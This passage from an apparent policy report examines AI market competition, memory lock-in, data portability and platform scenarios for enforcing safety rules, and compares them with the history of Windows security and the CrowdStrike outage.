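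Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that no model reliably met the organisation's standards. The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even when the task was well defined. Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, though AISI's results on short and long exercises show a similar pattern.

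Customers pay for this difference. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter after two years. They suggest a developer can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. If so, much of the premium disappears in about the time an open-weight model takes to catch up on general benchmarks.

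The next model then starts at a high price again. Du found that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, while flagship prices show no steady decline. Reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", making existing tasks much cheaper while the best closed models make new and more valuable tasks possible.

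No single company has exclusive hold of the newest capability. Mantell and Stewart list October 2026 scores on Epoch AI's general index of 169 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Gemini 4 Argon. A customer who needs the best model can still choose between three developers and use the competition between them to negotiate better terms.

However, some models are not for sale to everyone. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Anthropic, citing cybersecurity, restricted its Mythos models to selected companies. The OECD warns that selective access can give favoured companies an undue advantage and create hidden switching costs, since a company that leaves the developer may lose its early access. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through paid access for 12 days before Moonshot released the weights.

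Withheld models can also make the measured lag too short. Raschka counts the lag from a closed model's public release and notes that labs may have reached the same score earlier in private. If a lab had used a model internally for two months before releasing it, a three-month lag behind the market would be a five-month lag behind the lab.

### Too few chips to serve everybody

Bertrand's result also fails when suppliers run out of capacity. Suppose 100 customers want a model, and each of two suppliers has enough chips to serve 60. If one supplier cuts its price to cost, it can still serve only 60 customers. The other 40 have to buy from the second supplier, which can charge them more than cost even though its model is identical. Knowing this, the first supplier has less reason to cut its price.

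Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The shortage persists even though the industry is adding capacity at a rate that doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

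Anyone can download a large open-weight model for free, but running it for millions of customers takes the same scarce hardware as running a closed one. About 72 per cent of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, where Moonshot and Z.ai are based. An American cloud company can run their models on its own chips, so the hardware shortage limits Chinese companies' sales more than the spread of their models.

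Küsters and Kullas (2026), at the German think tank cep, reach a similar view of the whole market in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*. They think competition between models is working but concentration persists at other levels of the value chain, and they call computing power the most significant bottleneck.

### What the supply-chain map measures

Cen and colleagues provide one method for comparing several layers. Starting with 36 model developers, they searched for deals from November 2022 to October 2026 and collected 13,000 documents. They then used GPT-5.6 Luna, the inexpensive model that matched o3's exam score, to extract the relationships. Of the 50 entries they checked by hand, 45 were entirely correct, one had a wrong detail, and they could not verify the other four.

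They then calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for each layer, counting a company's share as its fraction of all relationships in that layer. With shares written as fractions instead of percentages, a monopoly scores 1 and four equal companies score 0.25. Computing and hardware scored 0.054, models 0.036 and data 0.026, about the same as 18, 28 and 38 equal companies would score.

The index counts all reported relationships equally, so a press release about a small software integration counts as much as an order for billions of dollars' worth of chips. The figure for models would be 360 on Akimitsu's percentage scale, compared with about 1,150 for the use of frontier models. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. Their search also covers model developers most thoroughly, because it began with them. The map is therefore better for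 comparing layers than for judging how much market power anyone has. Its finding that hardware is more concentrated than models matches Akimitsu's.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their measures support this: relationships have become more unequally distributed, and the most connected tenth of companies have a growing share of them. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which the paper defines as less concentration. The measures can diverge when many small companies join the network. If it grows from 1,000 companies to 3,000, the top tenth grows from 100 companies to 300, so the top tenth can gain share while each of the largest companies loses some. The evidence fits a growing group of well-connected companies, surrounded by many less connected ones, better than it fits one or two companies coming to dominate.

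### Last year's capability and this year's

Whether AI models are interchangeable depends mostly on how recently the capability a customer needs first appeared. What the best models could do a year ago is now close to a commodity. Many developers sell it, customers can switch suppliers with little technical work, and open-weight versions exist. Only a few firms have the newest capabilities, for about three months on general benchmarks and six or seven in cybersecurity, and during that time they can charge more or decide who gets access.

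Frontier labs can still supply capability that has become a commodity. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because those developers are also making each level of performance cheaper. Tabarrok uses the same comparison of o3 and Luna, both OpenAI models. A customer who moved from o3 to Luna saved more than 99 per cent while staying with OpenAI.

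The clinic's assistant could use any of dozens of models to move an appointment, so the router can choose among them on price. But if the clinic wanted an agent to search years of patient records for every prescription that conflicts with a later note, it might have only three or four suppliers this winter. By next winter it would probably have many more, including some whose models it could download and alter.

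## Who will own the memory and platform layers?

An AI company whose model is easy to replace can still keep its customers if they would lose something else by leaving, most likely memory. *The AI Agent Harness*, a practitioner's guide for companies that buy AI, ranks five parts of the harness by how hard they are to leave, and puts context and memory as the hardest. It argues that suppliers can advertise a choice of models because the harness, one level above the model, now keeps customers from leaving.

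How strongly memory locks in customers depends on its form, because they can copy and paste some kinds into a rival's product but can't transfer others at all.

### What an AI service remembers

A language model retains nothing between requests. When an assistant seems to remember someone, other software has stored information about them and added it to the new request. Whoever runs that store holds the memory, and they need not be the company that trained the model.

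The simplest kind of memory is a list of saved facts, such as a user's job or preferred tone, which can be moved by copying text. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored, and the user pastes the answer into Claude. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Google launched a similar tool for Gemini in March 2026. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) points out that software had assembled the profile in Google's demonstration from remarks scattered over months of chats. The user can't easily tell whether such a profile is complete. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, even the summary that ChatGPT shows users may omit details that ChatGPT draws on.

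Assistants also use retrieval, which means searching past conversations and documents for passages relevant to the current question. Most large chatbots let people download their conversations, but fewer can import conversations from another service. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Google and Meta import chat files from other services, while Claude accepts only a summary. Google's export contains separate pairs of prompts and responses, according to Attention Markets' *Liquifying Your AI Conversations*, so the order of a long discussion is lost. A user who switches must also reconnect email and other apps, because permission to read them doesn't transfer with the chats.

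Long jobs produce a third kind of memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when an agent's history outgrows that limit, the harness has to drop or condense some of it. OpenAI offers developers "compaction", which replaces a long history with a shorter item that keeps the important state. OpenAI encrypts this item, so a developer can save it and send it back to OpenAI but can't read it or use it with another company's model. Open Responses (2026), an open specification for connecting to models, has a standard field for compacted state, but the field's content is also encrypted, so adopting the format doesn't let other companies use the content. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum noted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* that compaction locks developers in if they discard the original conversation. Developers who keep the original can have another model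 condense it.

The last kind is hidden reasoning, which a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains that developers can either let OpenAI store this reasoning or receive it encrypted and send it back with the next request. OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days by default, but conversations that a developer chooses to save have no such limit. A customer who switches providers loses the hidden reasoning but keeps the answers.

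### How much the hidden state is worth

Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* argues that encrypted reasoning and compaction are a deeper form of lock-in than anything in the model. Its main evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules an agent must discover by playing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent with the benchmark's official harness. With compaction, and with its reasoning kept between turns, it scored 38.3 per cent and used a sixth as many output tokens.

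OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the same figures, for the public set of games, and describes the comparison in more detail. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The lower score therefore comes from an agent that kept losing its earlier reasoning, so it doesn't show how an agent with good, customer-controlled memory would perform. Mozilla.ai recommends that kind of memory and is building a product to support it.

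A later test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, comes closer to that comparison. It used a standard harness that let the model carry forward readable notes of its choosing. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with those notes and 98.6 per cent with OpenAI's hidden reasoning and compaction. The higher-scoring run was a third cheaper, at about $17,300 compared with $26,100. At the low setting, the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5 per cent using the notes and 98.0 per cent using OpenAI's system.

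Readable notes were clearly a poor substitute in these games. This may be partly because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness used Astra in a way it had not been trained for. A customer's harness designed around readable notes might do better than ARC Prize's, which is deliberately minimal.

This state also stops mattering when the job ends, so hidden reasoning discourages switching AI labs in the middle of a job much more than it ties a customer to one lab for years. A clinic that changes labs between jobs loses no state it still needs. If it switched while an agent was halfway through years of patient records, the agent would have to start again or continue from notes. A router that moves one long job between several companies' models would have the same problem at every move.

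### Moving the notes to another model

Longer-lasting memory can also become less useful when a new model reads it. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* with 48 artificial histories and 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from training. Two small open-weight models, one Llama and one Qwen, each turned the histories into memory, then answered the questions using the other's memory.

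Moving facts stored in a fixed structure (project A, deadline, Friday) from one model to another changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. With summaries in a model's own words, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when notes moved in one direction and fell by 13.3 in the other. Averaged over both directions, the loss did not exceed the five-point threshold that Goyal and Ray had set in advance. The quality of the notes may explain the difference, since in an earlier check Qwen's had kept 86 per cent of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 65 per cent. A customer can gain by switching if the old supplier took better notes than the new one would have.

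They also tried to repair the inherited notes. Rewriting them without the original history didn't bring the new model to 90 per cent of its normal performance in any of the 48 cases. With the original history, repair succeeded in 34 of the 48 in one direction. These were small models and scripted histories, so the exact figures won't carry over to a frontier lab's assistant, but the practical lesson probably will. A customer who holds the raw conversations and documents can rebuild the rest, while one who holds only a summary depends on what its writer included.

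### When memory becomes a switching cost

In the earlier example, two suppliers each had a marginal cost of 1, and a customer lost a fixed 0.5 by switching. With memory, that loss grows with use. Suppose it grows by 0.05 each month. After ten months the supplier can charge nearly 1.5, although it could charge a new customer only 1. If a rival then offers an import tool that recovers four-fifths of the memory, the loss falls to 0.1 and the highest price to just under 1.1.

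Companies trying to win customers therefore have more reason to build import tools than the company that already has them. The market roughly fits this pattern. In a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent, Gemini for 25 per cent and Claude for 7 per cent. Google and Anthropic both offer import tools. ChatGPT has no built-in way to import memory or history from Claude, according to MemoryPlugin's *Switch from Claude to ChatGPT without starting from scratch*, though MemoryPlugin sells a workaround.

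*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, as a prediction to test, that such costs will concentrate the market and that rights to move data will weaken the effect. Zou's survey gives some reason for doubt, since 43 per cent of users already send different tasks to different assistants and so have memory in more than one place. But most of the rest have tried a second assistant without coming to rely on it, and the survey doesn't show how far stored memory explains this.

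### Why the labs want to move up

Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* (July 2026) makes the fullest case that labs will try to own these layers. The two Princeton researchers think AI models fit the conditions for Bertrand competition unusually well, partly because the labs' costs are so similar. They expect competition to push the price of running a model towards its marginal cost once the chip shortage ends.

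The historical evidence covers six industries that needed heavy investment, including railways, telecoms and airlines. Most of the companies that built the infrastructure ended up with thin margins, and the profit went to businesses that used it. Cloud computing and chipmaking were partial exceptions. Cloud companies added services and contract terms that made leaving expensive, and TSMC came close to a monopoly in advanced chip manufacturing.

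Narayanan and Kapur also calculate that if investors need to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years, an AI industry with a net margin of 5 per cent would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP, so selling tokens at commodity prices can't pay for the build-out. Labs could get around this by becoming monopolies, which Narayanan and Kapur think unlikely, or by selling products in the layers above the model, where they can make it hard for customers to leave.

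They describe several ways to do that:

- **Embedding:** an AI system accumulates a company's documents, procedures and custom skills until replacing it means rebuilding them. The extreme case is a "digital worker" such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, which could pick up a team's unwritten knowledge.
- **Ecosystems:** other firms build on a lab's platform, which makes it more useful to each customer.
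- **Contracts:** prepaid credits, spending commitments and multi-year terms make it expensive to leave early.
- **Habit:** staff learn one company's tools and get worse at working without them. People can also grow attached to a model's manner, as OpenAI found when protests led it to bring back GPT-4o.

Messer gives Oracle as a precedent. Every database can run SQL, the standard language, but Oracle added its own, PL/SQL, for the business logic around it. Customers who used it could leave only by rewriting decades of code. Agent software could lock customers in similarly. *What should survive when you change AI tools* (2026) reports that Codex and Claude Code both let companies write reusable skills and "hooks", which run at set events, but each product has its own rules for finding and running them.

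Narayanan and Kapur explain well why labs want lock-in, but they are less convincing that labs will get it, and they concede much of this themselves. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed to take hold, and Claude's plugins are too few to keep users from leaving. Large customers will demand portability before they sign. The historical argument is also open to dispute, since their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation, more than competition, kept railways, electricity and telecoms from earning more. The whole forecast describes an industry in which expensive training runs no longer produce much better models, which hasn't happened yet.

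### Who else could own the customer

Much of the data that would make an AI system hard to replace belongs to customers of older software companies. It is stored in Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where the labs mostly can't reach it. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that labs could get around this by running the agents that work across those systems, provided open standards don't make the agents easy to replace.

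Office-software companies can also add AI to a contract the customer already has. When Microsoft puts Copilot into Microsoft 365, it appears to cost nothing extra, while the customer has to justify a new bill for a separate assistant. Dubach (2025), in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, thinks combining cloud, model, distribution and bundling is more likely to win than having the best model. Zou's figures show that Copilot and ChatGPT reach customers differently, with only 28 per cent of Copilot's paying users paying for it themselves, compared with 79 per cent of ChatGPT's. Yet Copilot was the main assistant for just 4 per cent of users, so people don't necessarily choose the assistant their employer provides.

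Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued for keeping harness, context and memory separate from the model, according to Inclusion Cloud's *What Is AI Harness*. This is sensible advice for customers and also good for Microsoft, which profits if many labs compete to supply models for its product. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, goes further and accuses the labs of wanting to absorb their customers' knowledge. SiliconANGLE's *Alex Karp, frontier models and the real fight for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes two camps. One expects the labs to dominate through better research and more computing power, while the other expects each company to own the software that holds its working knowledge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* is closer to the second camp. It argues that labs will gain little from a customer's experience where the customer keeps full control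 of its data, just as makers of machine tools gain little from their customers' experience.

Regulation strengthens the existing record-keepers in some fields. OpenAI switches off its improved memory by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells customers not to enter patient information when using the feature, because their health-privacy agreement doesn't cover the feature. A clinic on that product would have to keep its medication lists somewhere else, most likely in the system that already holds them.

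Device makers have access to data that AI labs and office software suppliers don't see. *Mi-Memory* (2026) describes a memory system that links records from phones, cars, homes, wearables and cameras, and stores them in the cloud or on the device. A company that held such a record could change the model behind its assistant without making users start again. The paper presents a design, however, and provides little evidence about whether people would accept it.

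*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) describes OpenClaw and NanoClaw, independent personal agents that work across platforms, keep their own memory and let the user choose any model, including a local one. Many people have given OpenClaw their files and passwords. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which works with technology companies on moving personal data, calls this "wildly insecure" in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). Even if the user owns the agent, sending everything to a lab's model may give the lab a fuller picture of the user than any single platform ever had, as *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) warns. Running an open-weight model at home avoids this, but such a model is somewhat less capable.

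### Standards and the right to leave

Open standards have gone furthest in connecting assistants to tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared way to link assistants to files or apps, so a pharmacy could build one connection for many assistants. The Bennett School (2025) reported that by September 2025 mainstream services were building with MCP and with A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. It doubted that commercial incentives would keep the field so open. An assistant's maker can still charge for the connection. Vonk (2026) compared five assistants in *Which AI assistant?* and found that free and paid plans differed most sharply in their connections to a user's own mail, files and apps.

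MCP makes tools replaceable but does not move memory. To help people move it, DTI has written a common format for exported conversations. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* describes the format and calls for direct transfers between services. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to have their data sent from one company to another, but DTI reports that companies mostly offer downloads. Import tools are also unevenly available. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* excludes work and school accounts and everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

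Regulators could change this. The Open Markets Institute and others have asked the European Commission to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest platforms. DTI's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) observes that labs now ship the model and harness as a single service. This makes it technically harder to separate a user's data from the service, but it also means a regulator has to instruct only one company.

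### Three scenarios

The contest could end in three ways, and each leaves a different party able to reach most users.

| Scenario | Who holds accounts and memory | Who picks the model | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs become the platforms | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | The lab | ChatGPT's memory, Claude Tag |
| Existing platforms rent models | Office, cloud and device companies | The platform | Copilot in Microsoft 365 |
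| An open, portable layer | The user or the user's company | The user | OpenClaw, MCP |

If labs become the platforms, very few companies would need to agree on a safety rule, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already make up most consumer use. Their owners could apply the rule both in the model and at the account level, and a government could order them to. Lock-in is bad for competition, but it would make the rule harder to escape, because an annoyed customer would have to leave years of memory behind. Lock-in would do little to stop someone planning a crime, who loses nothing by opening a blank account elsewhere.

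If existing platforms rent models from AI labs, the platform companies could control which models their users get. Microsoft, for example, could refuse to offer any model that had not passed a given test. A lab could still train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but the platform could send those requests to a different supplier. No single platform reaches everybody, so a rule meant to cover most users would have to apply to all the main office software, cloud and phone companies. These include Google, which is also an AI lab.

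If the memory and platform layers were open and portable, no company could impose a rule on most users. Labs would control the models they host, but a user could switch to an open-weight model and keep the same memory and tools. The people who maintain a standard can add a field that records, say, whether a doctor approved an order, but they can't make anyone fill it in truthfully. A general rule would have to be either a law that applies to a very large number of deployers or a restriction enforced through the chips and cloud services they all need.

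These scenarios can coexist. Consumers are closest to the one in which labs become the platforms, since most already use a lab's own application. Large companies are more likely to end up with platforms that rent models, because those platforms already hold their records and contracts. The open layer is most popular with developers and hobbyists, and it could spread if regulators enforce direct transfer or if open-weight models become good enough for most office work. The clinic's assistant fits the large-company scenario, because the platform stores the patient notes and the labs supply models through the router.

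## What happened to security when PCs were split into layers?

The PC industry has already been through the change some people forecast for AI. The machines became interchangeable, and power passed from the companies that sold them to the suppliers of their operating systems and processors. One of those suppliers, Microsoft, could then have made almost every PC safer, but for years it had little reason to.

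### How IBM lost control of the PC

In the 1970s IBM dominated business computing with its mainframes, which it sold with its own software and support. It paid little attention to personal computers while their buyers were hobbyists. Late in the decade, office workers began using Apple machines to run the spreadsheet program VisiCalc, and IBM decided to enter the market before another company set the standard for a business PC.

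Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson describe in *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope* how IBM gave the job of building its PC to a separate division in Florida and shielded it from the usual internal reviews. The division bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft. It also published the information other companies needed to make compatible parts and programs, without vetting those companies first.

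The IBM PC went on sale in 1981 and grew into a $4 billion business, which on its own would have been the world's third-largest computer company. But Microsoft had kept the right to license the operating system to others, and Intel sold its chips to anyone. Compaq and other firms built clones that ran the same programs, and buyers chose between them on price. When IBM tried to take back control in 1987 with a proprietary design, most clone makers ignored it. Programs needed Microsoft's software and Intel's processor, no matter who assembled the machine. The two companies earned most of the profit, as Christensen's theory would predict, and they decided how the parts fitted together.

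Bresnahan and colleagues blame IBM's troubles in the PC business on conflict with its mainframe division, which eventually won control of the business and ran it to suit mainframes. People more often blame IBM's decision to buy in the two parts that mattered, the chips and the software. If Bresnahan and colleagues are right, making those parts itself would not have saved IBM, and a closed PC might well have arrived too late to set any standard.

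### Who could fix Windows, and who paid when it failed

PC makers such as Dell had no right to rewrite Windows, so only Microsoft could fix its security flaws. Because Dell's competitors sold Windows with the same flaws, a customer who cared about security gained nothing by switching from Dell to Compaq.

Microsoft bore little of the cost when Windows failed. Its licences, like those of most software companies, disclaimed responsibility for damage and capped what a customer could recover at roughly the price of the software. Few customers could leave, because their programs ran only on Windows. Suppose a security review would cost Microsoft $100 million and save 100 million customers $10 each in lost time and repairs. The review would be worth $1 billion to customers, but Microsoft would gain nothing from it unless some of them would otherwise leave or sue.

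Another industry grew up to sell the missing protection. Symantec, McAfee and other companies made antivirus programs that watched for and blocked malicious software. The programs could not fix the flaws that let it in, and they protected only the people who paid. The companies also had no commercial reason to want a version of Windows that didn't need antivirus software.

### The worms and the memo

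The Internet made these flaws far more damaging, because an attacker no longer needed to get a disk into someone's computer. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, could reach any vulnerable computer online. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers running Microsoft's web-server software in under 14 hours. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September.

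On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all staff in a memo that "Trustworthy Computing" was the company's highest priority and that security would come before new features. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full and complained that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to make one simple change to its email program. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) was also cautious, counting this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, though the first backed by its top executive.

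Bill Gates's January 2002 memo changed how Microsoft worked. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the *New York Times*, 7,000 programmers stopped development in February 2002 for security training. Microsoft later built security checks into each stage of software development, a procedure it called the Security Development Lifecycle.

The worms continued, partly because a patch only works once it is installed. In January 2003 Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the Internet within ten minutes, through a hole in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. Blaster attacked Windows itself that August, less than four weeks after Microsoft released the patch.

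Microsoft responded for ordinary users with Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004. The update turned on the Windows XP firewall, which blocks unwanted connections and had been included but switched off since 2001. Microsoft could change that setting for nearly every user, which no PC maker or antivirus company could do, but it took almost three years to do so.

Microsoft took more than six years after releasing Windows 95 to make security its priority, and nine to turn on the firewall. The delay would be longer if counted from the mid-1980s, when PC programs already depended on its operating system, but attacks over the Internet were rare then, so Windows 95 is a fairer starting point.

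### Why Microsoft acted

No court or regulator forced the change. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributes the memo to Code Red, Nimda and an earlier email worm called "I Love You". But viruses had been a problem for Microsoft for years, and the reasons Gates gave in 2002 were more commercial. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, a set of products for running business over the Internet, and Gates warned that people would be unwilling or unable to use it unless they trusted the software. Fisher's *Gates* (2002) likewise describes an effort to repair the company's reputation before that launch.

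The timing supports this explanation. Customers with Windows on every desk could not easily leave Microsoft over poor security, but they could decline to buy something new. Insecurity began to cost Microsoft money when it needed existing customers to trust it with another part of their business. Internal persuasion also helped. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls explaining security flaws to Gates for two hours in December 2001 and giving him a book on the subject, which Gates read within days.

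A memo to staff is imperfect evidence of motive, because an executive will choose reasons that employees find persuasive. Even so, it is hard to find a point in this history when Microsoft spent heavily on security without expecting a commercial return.

### Locking the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has complete control over the machine. Device drivers, which let Windows work with hardware such as printers, often run there, and antivirus companies put their own code there too. A security program in the kernel can see everything and stop a malicious program before it starts. But if kernel code crashes, the whole computer crashes.

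With the 64-bit edition of Windows Vista, released to businesses in November 2006, Microsoft began to restrict what could run in the kernel. It required drivers to carry a digital signature, which identifies the maker and shows that nobody has altered the code. It also extended PatchGuard, a feature that stops other software from modifying the kernel. *Windows Vista Kernel Mode Security*, a technical review by Conover, a Symantec researcher, found that the changes dramatically reduced the kernel's exposure to attack but that several weaknesses remained.

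Symantec and McAfee objected to PatchGuard because their products relied on modifying the kernel to watch for suspicious behaviour. Microsoft had just begun selling its own security software, so it was blocking a method its new competitors used. Symantec lobbied the European Union, whose competition authority was already pursuing Microsoft. CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors* reported the October 2006 compromise, under which Microsoft would keep PatchGuard but write official interfaces to give rivals the information they needed.

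A weakness in driver signing lasted much longer. Microsoft had let outside companies issue signing certificates to driver makers. It ended that programme in 2021, but Neowin's *Microsoft is changing a Windows kernel policy that's been around for decades* notes that Windows kept trusting the old drivers after every certificate had expired. Microsoft withdrew that trust only in April 2026, and it still exempts some widely used drivers. Customers expect old equipment to work with new versions of Windows, and each restriction breaks something that some of them depend on.

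Secure Boot, introduced with Windows 8 in 2012, gave PC makers a part in security, though Microsoft makes most of the decisions that matter in practice. It checks the signature of the software that starts the computer, before Windows and its defenses are running. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that the PC maker usually owns the master key, while Microsoft maintains the list of software that Secure Boot must block. When Microsoft's original certificates began to expire in June 2026, most supported PCs received new ones through Windows Update, but Dell, HP and others still had to publish instructions for updating their own firmware.

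### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, which detects attacks on business computers. About 8.5 million Windows PCs crashed, and many could not restart. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations. Channel Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, but essential services relied on many of them.

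Computer Weekly's *Why is CrowdStrike allowed to run in the Windows kernel?* describes two faults. The update contained a bad file, and CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which should have rejected the file, had a bug that made it crash instead. Because Falcon ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too. Driver signing did not prevent this because Falcon's driver had a valid signature and the bad file was only data for the driver to read. CrowdStrike could change that data many times without a new approval.

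Competition between security companies did not help either. The market was worth nearly $15 billion and CrowdStrike had about a fifth of it, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Mandated interoperability cybersecurity* (2024). A hospital could choose among many suppliers, but most of them wanted the same access to the kernel, and a mistake by the one it chose could stop every computer in the building.

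### Did competition rules keep the kernel open?

After the outage, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a 2009 agreement with the European Commission, saying it gave makers of security software the same access to Windows that Microsoft has. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to new threats and had never raised the matter (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*).

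The text of the undertaking supports the Commission. Microsoft (2009) promised to document any Windows interfaces its own security products used and to make them available to competing products. This promise requires equal access but does not mention the kernel. Microsoft could have moved everyone's security software out of the kernel, as long as it moved its own product, Defender, as well. It could also have ended the undertaking in December 2019 by giving a year's notice.

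By 2024 security companies could protect Macs through an official Apple interface, without putting code in the kernel, so the technical problem had a solution. Computer Weekly reports that CrowdStrike software had caused similar trouble on Linux servers that April. The undertaking had nothing to do with Linux, so this is also evidence against Microsoft's explanation.

Microsoft has a partial defense. David Plummer, a former Windows developer, cited sources inside the company who said it had designed a safer interface for security products but the European ruling prevented its use. The undertaking's wording doesn't obviously forbid such an interface, but Microsoft had reason to expect opposition. Its rivals had gone to European regulators in 2006 over a much smaller restriction, and Kaspersky filed antitrust complaints about Defender in 2017. Windows also had decades of older software to support,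 while Apple had been more willing to drop support for its own.

Competition rules therefore made it harder for Microsoft to close the kernel, mainly by ruling out the option that suited it best, which was to keep only Defender inside. Microsoft lost some control over reliability as a result. But customers could choose their security software, and outsiders such as Conover had a motive to look for flaws in Microsoft's work.

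### What changed in Windows afterwards

Microsoft met security companies and government officials in September 2024 and announced its Windows Resiliency Initiative two months later. It now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, so that a faulty one disables a few machines before it reaches the rest. A company that fails the requirements loses access to the programme, a Microsoft vice-president told CRN (*Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*). As the owner of the operating system, Microsoft thus sets safety conditions for companies that compete with one of its own products.

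The larger change is a set of interfaces that let security products watch for and block suspicious activity from outside the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced their general release on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the outage. Eight products are due to adopt them by mid-2027, including Falcon and a preview version of Defender. According to Cimpanu's *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026), Microsoft involved its rivals in the design to avoid accusations of favouring Defender.

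The move out of the kernel is only partial. CrowdStrike describes the interfaces as a way to "augment" its protection in the kernel, and Microsoft has so far presented them as optional. Before the release, specialists told Channel Dive that security software would run more slowly outside the kernel and that malware could tamper with it more easily. Customers may switch off some of the protection if it slows their computers.

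### Where AI differs from Windows

Windows ran on more than 90 per cent of PCs in the early 2000s, and programs written for it generally ran nowhere else. No AI model is in that position. Rival models accept OpenAI's request format, so OpenAI can't use the format to impose a safety rule on them. A platform that holds a company's records, accounts and permissions is closer to Microsoft's position then. It may be able to enforce safety rules well before it has a reason to.

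A lab that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every customer in a day, while Microsoft had to wait for people to install patches. A faulty repair would spread just as quickly, unless the lab released it in stages. The developer of an open-weight model is in a worse position than Microsoft was, because it can't repair the copies people have downloaded.

Microsoft could usually close a security hole without removing anything customers wanted. Developers often can't do the same with a model's dangerous knowledge, because legitimate users want it too. Signatures are also less useful for agents, because they only show that code hasn't changed since somebody approved it. An agent with an unchanged model can still behave differently when its memory or instructions change, much as Falcon's approved driver crashed on a new file.

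The incentives may be weaker for some AI harms. Most victims of the worms were Microsoft's customers, who could complain and refuse to buy .NET. A clinic whose AI assistant renews the wrong prescription can put similar pressure on its supplier. But most victims of a weapon built with a model's help would never have bought anything from the lab.

Microsoft also had time to learn. Code Red, Slammer and Blaster were expensive, but the companies they hit were back at work within days or weeks, and each worm strengthened the case for paying for the next fix. A first serious biological attack might do far more damage than any of these worms before an AI supplier decided to invest in safety.

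## What happened when app stores became the gatekeepers of phones?

Microsoft let almost any program run on Windows and then spent years restricting what programs could do. Apple began with the opposite rule when it opened the iPhone's App Store in 2008, letting ordinary users install only apps it had approved. Google's rules for Android phones were looser, because owners could also install apps from outside its store. Both companies gained power over millions of other people's products, a power that mobile carriers had held before.

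### Why the carriers lost control

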